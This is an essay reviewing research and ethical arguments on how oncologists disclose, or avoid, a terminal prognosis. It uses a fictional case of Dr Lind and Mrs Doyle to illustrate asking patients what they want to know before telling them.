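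The doctor's emphasis may also matter. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* covers a study in which Robinson and colleagues recorded consultations with 141 patients. Patients were more likely to agree with their oncologist about the chance of cure if the oncologist had made at least one pessimistic statement. Optimistic statements made no difference to agreement.

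### Sadness, anxiety and depression

The patients in the American study who recalled an estimate were sadder than the others, by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Doctors are probably more willing to discuss how long patients have left when they are visibly declining, and such patients have other reasons to be sad. When Enzinger and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, their type of cancer, the hospital, age, sex and ethnicity, the gap shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in worry, with or without adjustment.

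The study included only 104 patients who had been told, so it could have missed a moderate effect on mood. It is often cited as showing that disclosure does no emotional harm, which is a little too strong. Judging by the reported significance level, the data fit anything from the told patients being about half a point less sad to their being nearly two points sadder. Major depression was also more common among them (10 of 102 patients, against 26 of 475). Their adjusted odds were 1.85 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 4.14, so the true effect could be nil or a fourfold increase.

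Patients who recalled a prognosis had much more realistic expectations. Among the roughly half of patients who were willing to estimate how long they would live, the median estimate was 12 months for those who recalled a prognosis and 48 months for those who did not, though the two groups lived about equally long (4.8 and 5.8 months). More than a third of those who did not recall a prognosis overestimated their survival by at least five years, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who did. Even patients who recalled a prognosis tended to expect more time than they remembered being told, since the median estimate they recalled from their doctors was six months.

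Patients with a do-not-resuscitate order expected to live a median of 13 months, while those without one expected a median of 60. Someone who thinks she has five years left has little reason to decide about resuscitation now.

### Trust in the doctor

The same interviews covered trust. Enzinger and colleagues called a relationship strong if the patient trusted and respected the doctor, felt respected and seen as a whole person, and was comfortable asking questions. Of the patients who recalled a prognosis, 71.2% had a strong relationship, compared with 67.8% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

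The researchers contrast this with the Houston experiment, in which the less optimistic doctor was rated lower on trustworthiness as well as compassion. They argue that frank conversations usually develop over time within a long relationship, which actors on a screen cannot reproduce. That is a fair point, and it partly answers Gilewski's question about whether patients would judge a familiar doctor differently. But Enzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the patients who had these conversations may have been the ones who asked for them. Their doctors may have judged them able to cope. A patient who felt hurt by a blunt prognosis and changed doctors would also have been rating the new doctor.

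Recordings remove some of these doubts because researchers don't have to rely on patients' memories. For *Impact of Prognostic Discussions on the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2018), Fenton, Duberstein and Kravitz followed 265 patients with advanced cancer who visited 38 oncologists in western New York and northern California. (Fenton also led the disputed study of satisfaction and mortality.) The researchers coded transcripts of the visits for how much the doctors said about prognosis. Patients rated the relationship before the visit, two to seven days after it and again at three months.

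The ASCO Post's *Discussion of Cancer Prognosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that the relationship did not worsen at either point. After three months, patients whose visits had included more prognostic discussion reported a somewhat stronger alliance with their oncologist. This improvement is less certain than the absence of harm, because it appeared on one of two scales, at one of two times, and only when the researchers measured the discussion from recordings, not from patients' own reports. The ratings also exclude patients who had died in the meantime.

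This finding bears on the American telephone survey, in which patients who gave perfect scores for communication were more often mistaken about their chance of cure. If frankness generally lowered patients' opinion of their doctors, ratings should have fallen after conversations about prognosis, but in this cohort they did not. That fits better with the explanation that hopeful patients rate their doctors highly whatever the doctors say. The comparison is not conclusive, because Weeks and colleagues asked about communication over several months, while Fenton and colleagues asked about the relationship around one visit. Oncologists in the cohort also chose how much to tell each patient, and may have told the most to those they knew best.

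### The mixed findings on emotion

The systematic review, which covered 18 studies published up to 2019 (including the three American cohorts above), is the broadest summary of this evidence. All five studies that looked at understanding found it was better among patients who had been told. Findings on the relationship with the doctor were neutral or favourable. Five studies looked at emotions, and their results were mixed:

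- Shin and colleagues found fewer symptoms of depression among women with metastatic breast cancer who had talked about their prognosis more often. Anxiety did not differ.
- Nakajima and colleagues found that staff at a Japanese hospital saw less anxiety in dying patients who knew from their doctors that the cancer was incurable.
- Enzinger and colleagues found no significant difference after adjustment.
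- Rumpold and colleagues let 50 Austrian patients with lung cancer choose how much to hear. Those who asked for cure rates or life expectancy found the consultation more distressing than those who declined, but they were no more anxious and no less satisfied.
- Cripe and colleagues obtained opposite results for depression and anxiety in the same 86 men.

Among men in Cripe's study who reported little or no discussion of their prognosis with the oncologist, those who thought it was poor tended to be more depressed. Among men who reported a full discussion, this link was not significant. This suggests that suspecting one is dying may be worse with nobody to discuss it with. But when oncologists reported a full discussion, men who thought their prognosis was poor were more anxious. The conversation may have made them anxious, or oncologists may have talked longest with anxious men.

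The findings of harm came from the two studies the reviewers rated lowest for quality, Cripe's and Rumpold's. That is somewhat reassuring, but Cripe's study also supplied part of the evidence for benefit. The reviewers could not explain why the results differed. They concluded that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes oncologists' fears, although most of it suggests that an honest prognosis has no effect or a good one.

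Hearing the news does upset people at the time. In an experiment by Sep and colleagues, 50 healthy women watched a doctor tell a patient that her cancer was incurable. At that moment the women's skin conductance rose, which is a sign of stress because it increases with sweating. It then fell faster if the doctor reassured the patient of support than if she said the same things without reassurance. In a similar Italian experiment by Danzi and colleagues, changes in heart rhythm also indicated stress in some of the women. A questionnaire filled in days or months later could easily miss such a reaction, so one study can find distress during the consultation and another can find no difference in mood afterwards, and both can be right.

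### Experiments with more and less explicit doctors

In video-vignette experiments, researchers control what the doctor says, so a doctor's own reasons for speaking plainly cannot affect the result. Van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues (2013), in *Explicit prognostic information and reassurance about nonabandonment*, showed four versions of a consultation to 104 participants, about half of whom were breast cancer patients or survivors and the rest healthy women. The patient in the videos was moving to palliative care for breast cancer. The doctor either gave explicit information about survival, with figures, or spoke in general terms, and either reassured the patient that she would not be abandoned or did not.

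Explicit information made participants less uncertain, more satisfied and more confident that they could deal with the future, and it did not change their anxiety. Reassurance had the same benefits and also lowered anxiety. Participants responded best to the version with both and worst to the version with neither, though for anxiety this pattern was not quite statistically significant. Van Vliet and colleagues add that a doctor who promises not to abandon a patient has to keep the promise.

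The experiment had almost no participants from outside western Europe, and doctors in parts of Asia are much less likely to disclose a poor prognosis. Mori, Fujimori and colleagues, including Bruera of the Houston group, therefore repeated it in Tokyo in *Explicit Prognostic Disclosure to Asian Women with Breast Cancer*. The participants were 105 women who had had surgery for breast cancer and had not relapsed. Each watched four videos, in random order, of a doctor discussing a relapse. The videos varied in how explicitly the doctor spoke and how much eye contact the doctor made.

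Uncertainty averaged 5.3 out of 10 after the explicit videos and 5.7 after the others, and satisfaction averaged 5.6 and 5.2. Anxiety did not differ significantly. The differences in uncertainty and satisfaction were small, and the Tokyo researchers had designed the experiment to detect one twice as large. Viewing order had a larger effect, with women 1.4 points more uncertain after the first video than after the last. When the researchers also adjusted for background factors, the effects of explicitness stayed the same size but were no longer significant, though they had planned the simpler comparison as the main one. The women rated the explicit videos as only slightly more explicit than the others (5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale), so a plainer doctor might have had a larger effect.

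Van der Velden, Smets and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger Dutch experiment, reported in *Effects of prognostic communication strategies on emotions, coping, and appreciation of consultations*. They asked 1,036 people who had never had cancer to imagine being a man with metastatic cancer of the oesophagus. Each person watched one video, in which the oncologist gave no information about life expectancy, explained that it was unpredictable, or gave an estimate in words or numbers.

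| Comparison | Anxiety | Uncertainty | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit against general prognosis (van Vliet and colleagues) | No significant difference | Lower | Higher |
| Reassurance against none (van Vliet and colleagues) | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Explicit against general prognosis (Mori and colleagues) | No significant difference | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Estimate against "unpredictable" (van der Velden and colleagues) | No significant difference | Depended on whether the person wanted to know | Higher |
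| Numbers against words (van der Velden and colleagues) | No significant difference overall | Lower | Slightly higher |

All the videos in the Dutch experiment made people more anxious, by 2.7 points on an 18-point scale when the oncologist left out life expectancy and by 3.0 when she gave it. Negative feelings also rose slightly more when she gave an estimate, but neither difference was significant. Most of the distress therefore seems to come from imagining metastatic cancer, which tact about numbers can't prevent.

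Participants who heard that the prognosis was unpredictable rated their satisfaction with the information at 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for those who heard an estimate. These results suggest that most people would prefer an imperfect estimate to none, though the oncologist in the second-opinion recordings who never offered estimates may have thought this kinder. A companion paper, *Effects of Prognostic Communication* (2024), reports that disclosure, particularly with numbers, helped participants understand the prognosis and make informed decisions about treatment.

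### Whether patients prefer optimism

These experiments don't necessarily contradict the one in Houston, where patients thought the more optimistic doctor more compassionate. In Houston, one doctor said more treatment might be possible and the other ruled it out. In the Dutch and Japanese videos about breast cancer, the patient was incurable in every version, and the versions differed only in how precisely the doctor explained what that meant. People can like a doctor better for offering a better prospect and still prefer plain information when the prospect is the same.

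The experiments also measured different outcomes. The Houston experiment measured perceived compassion but not mood after the videos, and none of the other three used the compassion scale. Nobody has shown that explicit figures make a doctor seem kinder. In the Dutch experiment, trust in the oncologist was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 whatever she said about life expectancy.

The claim that patients prefer optimism is therefore too broad. Dr Lind might seem less compassionate to Mrs Doyle if he tells her that no treatment is left. He has less reason to expect this if he replaces "some time" with a range of months, and she may be more satisfied with him. This is most likely if she has asked. The patient in the Tokyo videos asked for her prognosis, and Mori and colleagues note that an explicit answer might have been received less well if nobody had requested it.

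Participants were also well enough to take part in an experiment, and could stop imagining when the video ended. Women who have relapsed may react much more strongly than women who fear a relapse. In Tokyo, nine of the women who declined to take part cited the psychological burden, and an explicit doctor might have upset them most.

### Hope

In 2010, Thomas Smith and colleagues tested whether frank information takes away hope. They gave 27 patients with advanced cancer printed decision aids that frankly described the likely results of treatment, and found that the patients' hope did not fall afterward. The study had no comparison group, and it was so small that the average could hide a loss of hope in a few patients. People willing to read such a sheet may also be people whose hope does not depend on avoiding it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that honest figures routinely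 destroy hope.

Patients disagree about whether survival statistics are hopeful. In the Australian survey by Hagerty and colleagues, 30% of patients with metastatic cancer rated them as hopeful, 32% as not hopeful and 38% as neither. Patients agreed much more about other things a doctor might say, and 87% found it hopeful to hear that their pain would be controlled. A doctor can therefore give a dying patient hope without suggesting that she might live longer.

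How a doctor presents a figure could also matter. In the Australian experiment, Kiely and colleagues found that 68% of 505 people thought three survival scenarios would convey hope, but only 44% thought a single median would. However, when van der Velden and colleagues tested similar scenarios with Dutch participants, adding a best or worst case to the standard estimate changed nothing, including hopelessness and fighting spirit. The Australians could compare both formats, while each Dutch participant saw only one. Patients also hear only one version, so a range may not feel much more hopeful to them than a median.

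### Why patients who know may feel worse

Accurate awareness of the prognosis does not seem to have one fixed effect on how people feel. In their introduction, Epstein and colleagues cite research linking it with anxiety and worse quality of life. The title of the 2025 Chilean study states its result: *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*. The systematic review, however, cites five studies that linked accurate understanding with better quality of life.

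Illness itself could produce a link between knowing the prognosis and being distressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients are very ill and 100 are fairly well. Half of the very ill and a fifth of the others are distressed, whether or not they know the prognosis. Sixty of the very ill know it, but only 20 of the others do, because patients who are getting worse find it easier to foresee the outcome. Of the 80 who know, 34 are distressed (43%), compared with 36 of the 120 who do not (30%). A survey would find this clear association even though knowing has made nobody more distressed. Researchers can adjust for illness, but their measures of it are crude, and a patient may feel that she is getting worse before any scan shows it.

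Low mood could also make patients seem more aware of their prognosis. A depressed patient may expect the worst about everything, including her survival, and in advanced cancer that expectation is often correct. Some patients counted as aware may therefore have low mood for reasons that have little to do with knowing their prognosis.

Even so, learning that one is going to die soon probably causes some distress, so part of the association is probably real. But the way a patient finds out seems to matter. Yun and colleagues, whom the reviewers cite, found that patients who discovered by chance or from their worsening condition that they were terminally ill reported a lower quality of life than patients who had heard it from a doctor. If Dr Lind says nothing, Mrs Doyle may still find out in one of these worse ways.

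Studies of disclosure and studies of awareness can therefore both be right. In the American cohort, patients who had been told their prognosis were 32 percentage points more likely to call themselves terminally ill. Suppose that being told caused the whole difference, and that knowing made a patient one point sadder on the ten-point scale. Telling everyone would then make the group about a third of a point sadder on average. A study with 104 told patients cannot detect so small a change, but a study of awareness might well detect the full point. A doctor who reads only the disclosure studies will underestimate how hard the knowledge can be for patients who take it in.

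### Coping, acceptance and the patients who fare worse

Knowing a prognosis is also different from accepting it. One patient may understand that she has months to live and think of little else, while another understands it equally well and has started writing letters to her grandchildren. Studies that measure only what patients know, with questions such as "Is your cancer curable?", average the two together, so their results depend on how many of each they recruited.

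The experiments give some idea of who finds explicit information hard. In the study by van Vliet and colleagues, explicitness tended to leave "high monitors" more anxious and less satisfied than others, even though they respond to a threat by seeking detailed information. In Tokyo, women who usually respond to stress emotionally, for instance by becoming tense or blaming themselves, were more uncertain and less satisfied after the videos, whichever version they saw.

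Van der Velden and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who tolerate uncertainty poorly. Numbers left them more anxious than words did, whereas people who tolerate uncertainty well were less anxious after numbers. Those who tolerate it poorly also trusted the oncologist more when she did not mention life expectancy. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that an estimate is itself uncertain, and that a set of figures for survival with and without chemotherapy, in good and bad cases, may raise more questions than it answers. An oncologist who addresses these patients' feelings and promises to go on caring for them might help them more than one who gives more precise figures.

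About 9% of participants in the same experiment preferred not to know their life expectancy. They were less uncertain, and found the information more desirable, when the oncologist called the prognosis unpredictable than when she gave an estimate. So "nobody can say" is a poor answer for most people, but a few welcome it, and a doctor can't tell from the diagnosis which patients will. Van Vliet, quoted in Americans for BGU's *Improving Palliative Breast Cancer Care* (2013), advises doctors to ask before giving explicit information, since they can add more later but can't take any back.

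The way a doctor delivers an honest prognosis can hurt the patient. The patients interviewed for *Discussing prognosis and the end of life* were generally pleased with how their doctors had talked about the prognosis, and some found it easier with a doctor they had known for a long time. But one woman with chronic lung disease described a doctor who told her, with his hand still on the doorknob, that her situation "really sucks", which hurt her badly. A study that recorded only whether patients had heard a prognosis would have missed the difference between her experience and the others'.

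### Few randomised tests with real patients

All the randomised evidence on how explicitly doctors should discuss prognosis comes from people watching videos. The reviewers consider it ethically unfeasible to vary disclosure in real consultations, where doctors would have to withhold the prognosis from some patients who asked for it. Researchers can instead randomise help with the conversation. In one such trial, according to The Hospitalist's *Improving communication between cancer pts and docs* (2016), training both oncologists and patients did not significantly improve patients' understanding of their prognosis, so the trial could not show how better understanding affects them.

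The follow-up is short too. Enzinger and colleagues measured distress once, and Fenton and colleagues followed the patient-doctor relationship for three months. Few studies have tracked the same patients' moods from the day they heard the prognosis until near the end of their lives, though a doctor would most want to know how mood changes over that period.

Researchers have found that patients who hear an honest prognosis understand their situation better, and have found no lasting harm, on average, to their mood or their trust in the doctor. Some patients are distressed, at least for a time, and distress may be more common among those who dislike uncertainty or did not want to be told. The findings are most reassuring for patients who ask, and offer much less guidance on a patient like Mrs Doyle, who has not asked and may not want to know.

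## Whether a doctor may go along with a patient's avoidance

Mrs Doyle has not asked how long she will live, so Dr Lind could leave the subject alone and believe he is respecting her wishes. Some doctors have defended this silence when the patient seems to want it. Others think doctors use the patient's wishes as an excuse.

### The case for going along

Paul Helft, an oncologist and ethicist, made the best-known defence in a 2005 essay called *Necessary Collusion*. He defended a way of talking in which patients largely control how much they hear about the prognosis and may avoid it altogether. His reasons, with some that other doctors have added, make an argument in five steps:

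1. Some patients do not want to hear their prognosis.
2. A patient has a right to decline information about herself.
3. Optimism makes the time she has left better, and bad news may destroy it.
4. The prognosis is uncertain, and patients take it in better gradually.
5. A doctor may therefore follow the patient's lead on how much to say, even if this leaves her too hopeful.

Back and Arnold (2006), in *Discussing Prognosis*, estimate that about 20% of patients either do not want to discuss their prognosis or want to hear only good news. But according to Hoff and Hermerén, far fewer patients want limited information than many doctors assume. Helft suggested that many patients who ask what will happen to them do not really want bad news, and would like the doctor to put everything in the best light even if he has to withhold or distort some facts. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because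 a doctor who believed it could discount any question, and a patient who did want the truth would have no way to convince him.

*Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* (2012) gives a more detailed account of the right to decline information. A patient may reasonably fear that a candid prognosis, or the burden of deciding, will harm her. If she asks the doctor to be vague, the choice is her own. The article calls this "voluntary diminished autonomy", a term it prefers to Helft's. A doctor who tells her anyway acts paternalistically, because he overrides her decision for her own good. But with less information she is less able to decide about treatment, so patients who make this choice often leave the decisions to the doctor, a relative or a religious leader.

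One of the letters in the BMJ in 2001 replying to the Dutch study defended optimism from clinical experience. It claimed that patients and their families rarely regret optimism, because it lets them go on holiday and make plans that they would not make if they were waiting to die. It also criticised the Dutch researchers for supporting their claim about regret with a single anecdote. That criticism is fair, but the letter's own evidence is only its writers' impressions, and relatives who regret the silence may not go back to the clinic to say so. Optimism can also make people put things off, as with Mrs Doyle, who is planning a holiday for the summer after next because she thinks she has time.

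In *Hope Versus Expectation*, the oncologist Maurie Markman makes a more careful defence, asking what is wrong with hope if it helps patients and does not interfere with the decisions they will need to make near the end of life. Few people would object to hope on those terms, but a doctor can't tell whether hope is interfering with a patient's decisions unless he knows what she believes and what she is deciding.

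*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* reports that patients often do not expect a doctor to know exactly how long someone has left, so uncertainty is a weaker reason for silence than it seems. A better argument for silence is that patients need time. *Navigating and Communicating about Serious Illness and End of Life* (2024) treats even extreme hopefulness as a normal part of coming to terms with a poor prognosis. But it concludes that clinicians should help patients towards awareness of their prognosis, which they can't do by waiting indefinitely.

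Gregory Kalemkerian, another oncologist, objected in a reply to Helft that the argument works only if the main purpose of cancer care is to maintain hope. In his view, the purpose is to look after the patient's physical, psychological and practical needs, and hope is only one part of that. *Compassionate Honesty* (2010), which Kalemkerian co-wrote with Loprinzi, Schapira and others, describes the exchange and presents Helft's essay as resting mainly on the doctor's duty to provide hope. That summary may emphasise the point Kalemkerian had attacked. His objection does not affect the patient's right to decline prognostic information, which would hold even if honesty did not harm hope.

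### The case against

The palliative care physician Kyle Edmonds has made a recent case against silence. Edmonds (2026), in *The collusion in discussing prognosis with cancer patients*, describes a doctor and a patient who move quickly from the prognosis to the plan, and who both leave the room feeling that the visit went well. His argument and similar ones come down to four steps:

1. A patient can't decline information that she does not know exists.
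2. Her decisions about treatment, and about how to spend her remaining time, depend on the prognosis.
3. Silence also spares the doctor, so he is a poor judge of whether she wants it.
4. A doctor may therefore not treat a patient's silence as a refusal.

Edmonds compares a patient who does not know her prognosis to a voter whose ballot has the candidates' names blacked out. The comparison fits Mrs Doyle, who thinks Dr Lind has told her what matters and so has not chosen to go without the information. But a patient who knows that the doctor has an estimate and asks him not to share it is more like a voter who has chosen not to read the names. Edmonds overlooks this kind of patient when he writes that autonomy without information "is a fiction".

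Doctors have their own reasons to avoid discussing prognosis. Edmonds reports that 60% of physicians find survival estimates stressful and difficult to make, and that American doctors can bill for procedures but not for spending forty-five minutes telling a family the truth. Only 14% of oncologists would discuss hospice immediately with a patient newly diagnosed with metastatic cancer. None of this makes silence wrong, since the patient may want it too. But a doctor who benefits from a patient's silence should, if he can, ask her why she is silent rather than rely on his own impression.

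Some of Edmonds's evidence is weaker. He cites a study in which 93% of 179 people making decisions for relatives in intensive care thought avoiding the prognosis was an unacceptable way to maintain hope. They needed the information to decide for someone else, so their answers do not show what patients want to hear about themselves. He also admits that most of the research concerns cancer, that it applies less clearly to heart failure or dementia, and that in some families the honest course may involve other people and another language.

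The two arguments conflict only over patients who have said nothing either way. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients prefer not to know, as Back and Arnold's estimate roughly implies, and that half of the other 80 would raise the subject themselves. A doctor who waits for questions leaves 40 people without information they want, and a doctor who tells everyone imposes it on 20 who don't want it. Asking each patient what she wants to know should avoid most of both mistakes. The half is only an assumption, but waiting fails more patients than telling everyone does unless at least three-quarters of the 80 would raise the subject. The two mistakes may not be equally bad, though, because the doctor can still tell the 40 later.

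A patient whose doctor suddenly asks whether she wants to know her prognosis may guess that it is bad. The doctor can largely avoid this by asking every patient early, as Viale proposed. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* recommends asking patients how they want to receive results when explaining the test.

### What not knowing can cost

A 1998 American study by Jane Weeks and colleagues is often cited as evidence that patients' decisions depend on what they believe about their prognosis. Among hospital patients with advanced lung or colon cancer, those who were more optimistic about how long they would live more often preferred treatment aimed at extending life over care aimed at comfort. Patients with that preference also tended to receive more aggressive care, but they did not live longer once the researchers adjusted for how ill they were.

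The study could not show whether optimism led patients to choose aggressive care, because the researchers did not assign patients to more or less accurate beliefs. A preference for aggressive care may instead produce the optimistic estimate, since a patient who is determined to fight may tell an interviewer that she expects to live.

A 2008 study by Alexi Wright and colleagues followed people with advanced cancer until they died. Patients who remembered discussing end-of-life care with their doctor were less likely to be on a ventilator or in intensive care in their last week, and they entered hospice earlier. They were no more depressed than the others. Relatives of patients who had received aggressive care tended to fare worse in bereavement.

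Patients who are ready to have such a discussion may already want less treatment. Wright and colleagues matched patients on the characteristics they had measured, which did not include readiness. The discussions were also about what care patients wanted, and a doctor can ask about that without giving a survival estimate. The patients came from the same research project as those in the study by Enzinger and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence that frank talk does no lasting harm to mood.

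According to *Incurable but not hopeless*, patients with incurable cancer more often receive the end-of-life care they prefer if they know their prognosis, and mistaken beliefs about it can lead to late referral to palliative care and more aggressive treatment. In a 2019 paper on breast cancer, cited by Deliyanidis and colleagues, Bergqvist and Stang observed that collusion led doctors to prescribe chemotherapy late in the illness.

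One of the essays that Loprinzi and colleagues review describes doctors sending patients with advanced cancer home to get stronger for chemotherapy, much as the hopeful doctor in the Houston videos suggested. Often the patient comes back to the emergency department in a life-threatening condition, and the family has to make hard choices without having understood how ill the patient was. Patients who spend their last months on treatment that is unlikely to work may also miss the chance to plan for their relatives, ask forgiveness, give thanks or say goodbye.

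Many patients feel immense pressure to continue treatment even when their oncologists are clear about its limits, according to a commentary summarised in the NHS's *Chemotherapy Use Performance Status and Quality of Life*. The commentators want the default to be no active treatment when an oncologist expects a patient to die within six months. Oncologists who see a compelling reason for chemotherapy would first have to record a conversation about the prognosis and the patient's goals and fears. This rule would make it harder to keep avoiding the prognosis, but it could also force the conversation on a patient who has declined it.

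### A patient who refuses numbers

Back and Arnold describe Mr X, a 44-year-old man whose lymphoma has come back within a year of treatment. He does not want to talk about prognosis at all, because the numbers don't matter to him and he has to do whatever gives him the best chance. Helft's argument fits him well, since he knows there is a prognosis and has chosen not to hear it.

Many doctors would drop the subject at this point, but Back and Arnold advise asking Mr X why he would rather not talk about it. He may be afraid of becoming sadder, or worried about how the news would affect his wife, and the doctor can help with either. The doctor then considers privately whether Mr X needs the information now. Mr X's next step is more chemotherapy and a discussion of a stem-cell transplant, which Back and Arnold think can go ahead that day without a detailed talk about prognosis. The doctor asks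 permission to raise the subject again, because people's interest in their prognosis changes.

Back and Arnold say that decisions do not always require the patient to understand detailed prognostic information. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* is stricter about consent. It holds that a patient who has declined relevant information cannot give informed consent and should not be asked to sign the usual form. Instead, he should sign one confirming that the doctor offered the information, that he received as much as he wanted, and that he has entrusted the informed decision to a named person who knows the benefits, risks and alternatives. That seems right for a transplant, which can itself kill, and it also protects Mr X better than his signature on a form he has not understood.

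A patient who wants no numbers may still agree to hear that the treatment will not cure her. The doctor has to make this clear, but in one of Back and Arnold's model conversations the doctor does not. A religious patient who has declined to hear her prognosis agrees to hear how often chemotherapy works, and the doctor explains that it shrinks the cancer in four people out of ten but never tells her whether it can cure her. Mrs Doyle made her mistake after hearing a very similar explanation.

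Sometimes a refusal puts the patient at risk. Suppose Mrs Doyle declines all information and then mentions that she will make peace with her sister once the treatment is over. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* would let a doctor override a competent patient's wishes only if five conditions hold:

- she faces a significant harm that someone could prevent;
- overriding her wishes will probably prevent it;
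- the expected benefits outweigh the risks to her;
- persuasion has failed and there is no reasonable alternative;
- the doctor limits her autonomy as little as possible.

Dying before she reconciles with her sister would be a serious harm, but telling her the prognosis against her will probably wouldn't prevent it. Back and Arnold warn that patients often don't take in information they didn't want, and may conclude that the doctor is not on their side. Dr Lind would also have to try and fail to persuade her first. He could say that he respects her wish but sees a reason to talk about the future, because it might affect what she does about her sister. She might then agree to hear only that she shouldn't wait. Back and Arnold call this negotiating for limited disclosure, and it would achieve most of what overriding her could.

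Going along with a patient's refusal to hear bad news does not permit a doctor to lie. Loprinzi and colleagues describe an Italian woman who asked not to hear bad news and wanted to continue chemotherapy. Her doctors and family gave her an infusion of vitamins at home and told her it was chemotherapy, and she died peacefully. Loprinzi and colleagues think that most oncologists would be uncomfortable with the deception, though they find the published discussion of it thoughtful and compassionate. The deception may well have made her happier, but her request not to hear bad news was not a request for a false treatment. If she had found out, she would have had reason to doubt everything else her doctors had told her, including that they would control her pain.

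By contrast, a patient in another essay they review had received a realistic account of her cancer before she asked her oncologist to be more optimistic, and the oncologist agreed. She knew what she was asking the doctor to leave out, so the hopeful talk did not mislead her.

### A patient who asks indirectly

Mrs Y, another of Back and Arnold's examples, worries both about knowing and about not knowing, and asks the doctor what she should do. Other patients say they want to talk, then look away or change the subject. Helft's argument would allow a doctor to let such patients set the pace. But a patient who hints has asked a question, and a doctor who answers with the date of the next scan has avoided it. The oncologist who asked a woman with breast cancer what she did apart from work also avoided her question.

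Ambivalence is probably common. According to *Communicating about the end of life*, people with advanced cancer frequently swing between hopefulness, resignation and realism. A doctor who sees such a patient only once may therefore mistake a passing mood for a settled wish.

Back and Arnold suggest that the doctor say that the patient seems to have reasons both for wanting to know the prognosis and for not wanting to, and then ask about each. In their example, a man starting palliative chemotherapy asks whether the news is bad, and says he does not want to know if it is. He fears becoming depressed and feeling that he is on a timeline, but he thinks knowing would help him plan and help his family. He decides to talk to his wife, and the doctor promises to ask again at the next visit.

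This visit does not meet the earlier definition of collusion, because the doctor and the patient have both said they are leaving something out and have agreed when to come back to it. It looks like collusion if judged only by what the man learned, since he goes home without his prognosis and the doctor ends by saying there is a lot they can do to treat the cancer.

A patient who asks directly how much time she has may want to know something else, such as whether to stop work or whether she will be in pain. Schapira and colleagues recommend asking her why she wants to know before answering. This can be a good way to find out what she needs, but a doctor could also use it to avoid the question, and he still owes her an answer if she wants one.

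*Uncertainty may be the key to difficult conversations about blood cancer* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports on a Danish analysis of 25 conversations between patients with serious blood disorders, their relatives and clinicians. The conversations went more easily when clinicians followed the patients' cues and shifts in openness, and the researchers think that uncertainty about the prognosis can help start a conversation about the future. This evidence is only suggestive because the sample is small. Still, Dr Lind could tell his patient that he doesn't know exactly what will happen and ask whether she would like to talk about what might, whereas doctors in the Dutch recordings used the same uncertainty to close the subject.

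### A family that expects to be told first

*Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* opens with Mrs K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish woman with two small children and pancreatic cancer that has spread to her liver. Her family asks the oncologist not to tell her how serious it is. They explain that in their culture, doctors should inform her husband, who will decide with his rabbi what is best for her to know. When her family is out of the room, she tells a junior doctor more than once that she wants to know what is happening. She also says she needs hope and that nobody is talking to her.

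The right to decline information belongs to the patient, so her family cannot use it on her behalf. If she had asked the doctor to speak only to her husband, the doctor could have done so, because relying on her family would have been her decision. But she has said the opposite, so keeping the prognosis from her would override her wishes. Her plea for hope does not change that, because the doctor can tell her how ill she is and still offer her things to hope for.

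Doctors sometimes treat such requests as a matter of culture and comply. The article argues that these doctors would often be wrong about what the patient wants. People within a culture accept some of its norms and reject others, and studies have not been able to predict an individual's wishes from geography, religion, age or education. Relatives often misjudge those wishes too. The doctor therefore has to ask the patient whether she wants to hear the results alone, hear them with her family, let her family hear first, or let her family decide what she hears.

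The patient's choice may not be free. In the article's hypothetical case, the patient's husband says he will feel betrayed if she does not let him talk to the doctors, and she cancels her meeting with the oncologist. She may be putting her marriage first, as she is entitled to do, or giving in to a threat. The oncologist should ask her about it again, but may never be sure which. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that families may also let the doctor explain the treatment as long as he does not name the diagnosis. A patient who wants to know more than that is in the same position as Mrs K. M., even if her family has been gentle about it.

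The cases suggest that a doctor may leave the prognosis undiscussed if the patient has chosen this, knows that there is more to tell, and does not need it for a decision she is about to make. He should also ask again later. Mrs Doyle meets none of these conditions. She has not declined to hear her prognosis, she thinks she has heard the important news, and she is deciding about chemotherapy without knowing what it can do.

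### Asking before telling

In a method often called ask-tell-ask, the doctor first asks what the patient understands and how much she wants to know. He then tells her that much in plain words and asks what she understood. When discussing survival time, he can give a best, a typical and a worst case instead of a single figure. He can also say that he hopes for the best while helping her prepare for the worst.

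Suppose Dr Lind tries this before the second course of chemotherapy. He asks Mrs Doyle what she expects the treatment to do, and she says it gives her a one in three chance of getting rid of the cancer. "I don't think I explained that well," he says. "Would it be all right if I told you what it can and can't do?" She nods. He tells her that the tumours shrink in about one person in three, which can give people more time, but that he cannot cure the cancer. Then he stops talking. Eventually she says she had thought a cure was the whole point, and he says he is sorry, and that he wishes it were.

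After a while the doctor tells his patient that some people like to know how much time they might have and others would rather not, and asks which she prefers. She doesn't want a date. "I couldn't give you one," he says, "but I could give you a range." She asks for it. He says that out of a hundred people in her situation, about ten live for nearly three years or more, about fifty live between four and twenty months, and about ten die within six weeks. "I hope you're one of the people who do very well. I'd also like us to be ready if you're not."

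She says she had planned to rent a house by the sea the summer after next. He says she might still manage it, but most people in her situation would not live that long, and he asks whether she could go sooner. Before she leaves, he asks what she will tell her husband. "That it isn't going away, and that we're going at Easter," she says.

His range comes from his original estimate of ten months. If deaths occur at a steady rate and half of the patients die within ten months, the share still alive after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/10). That gives 90% after six weeks, 75% after about four months, 25% after twenty months and 10% after 33 months. A real oncologist would use survival data for her type of cancer, but the calculation shows how widely survival can vary around a median of ten months. Mrs Doyle could reasonably plan a holiday at Easter but would be unwise to count on the one she had planned.

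If she had said no when Dr Lind offered to explain, he should have asked what worried her about hearing the explanation. He might then have told her he thought one fact could change her decision about treatment, and asked whether she would hear only that. She would still have been free to refuse.

### Whether doctors can learn it

Loprinzi and colleagues write that communication skills "can be taught", and most of the evidence supports this claim when the measure is how doctors talk. It is much harder to show that patients benefit.

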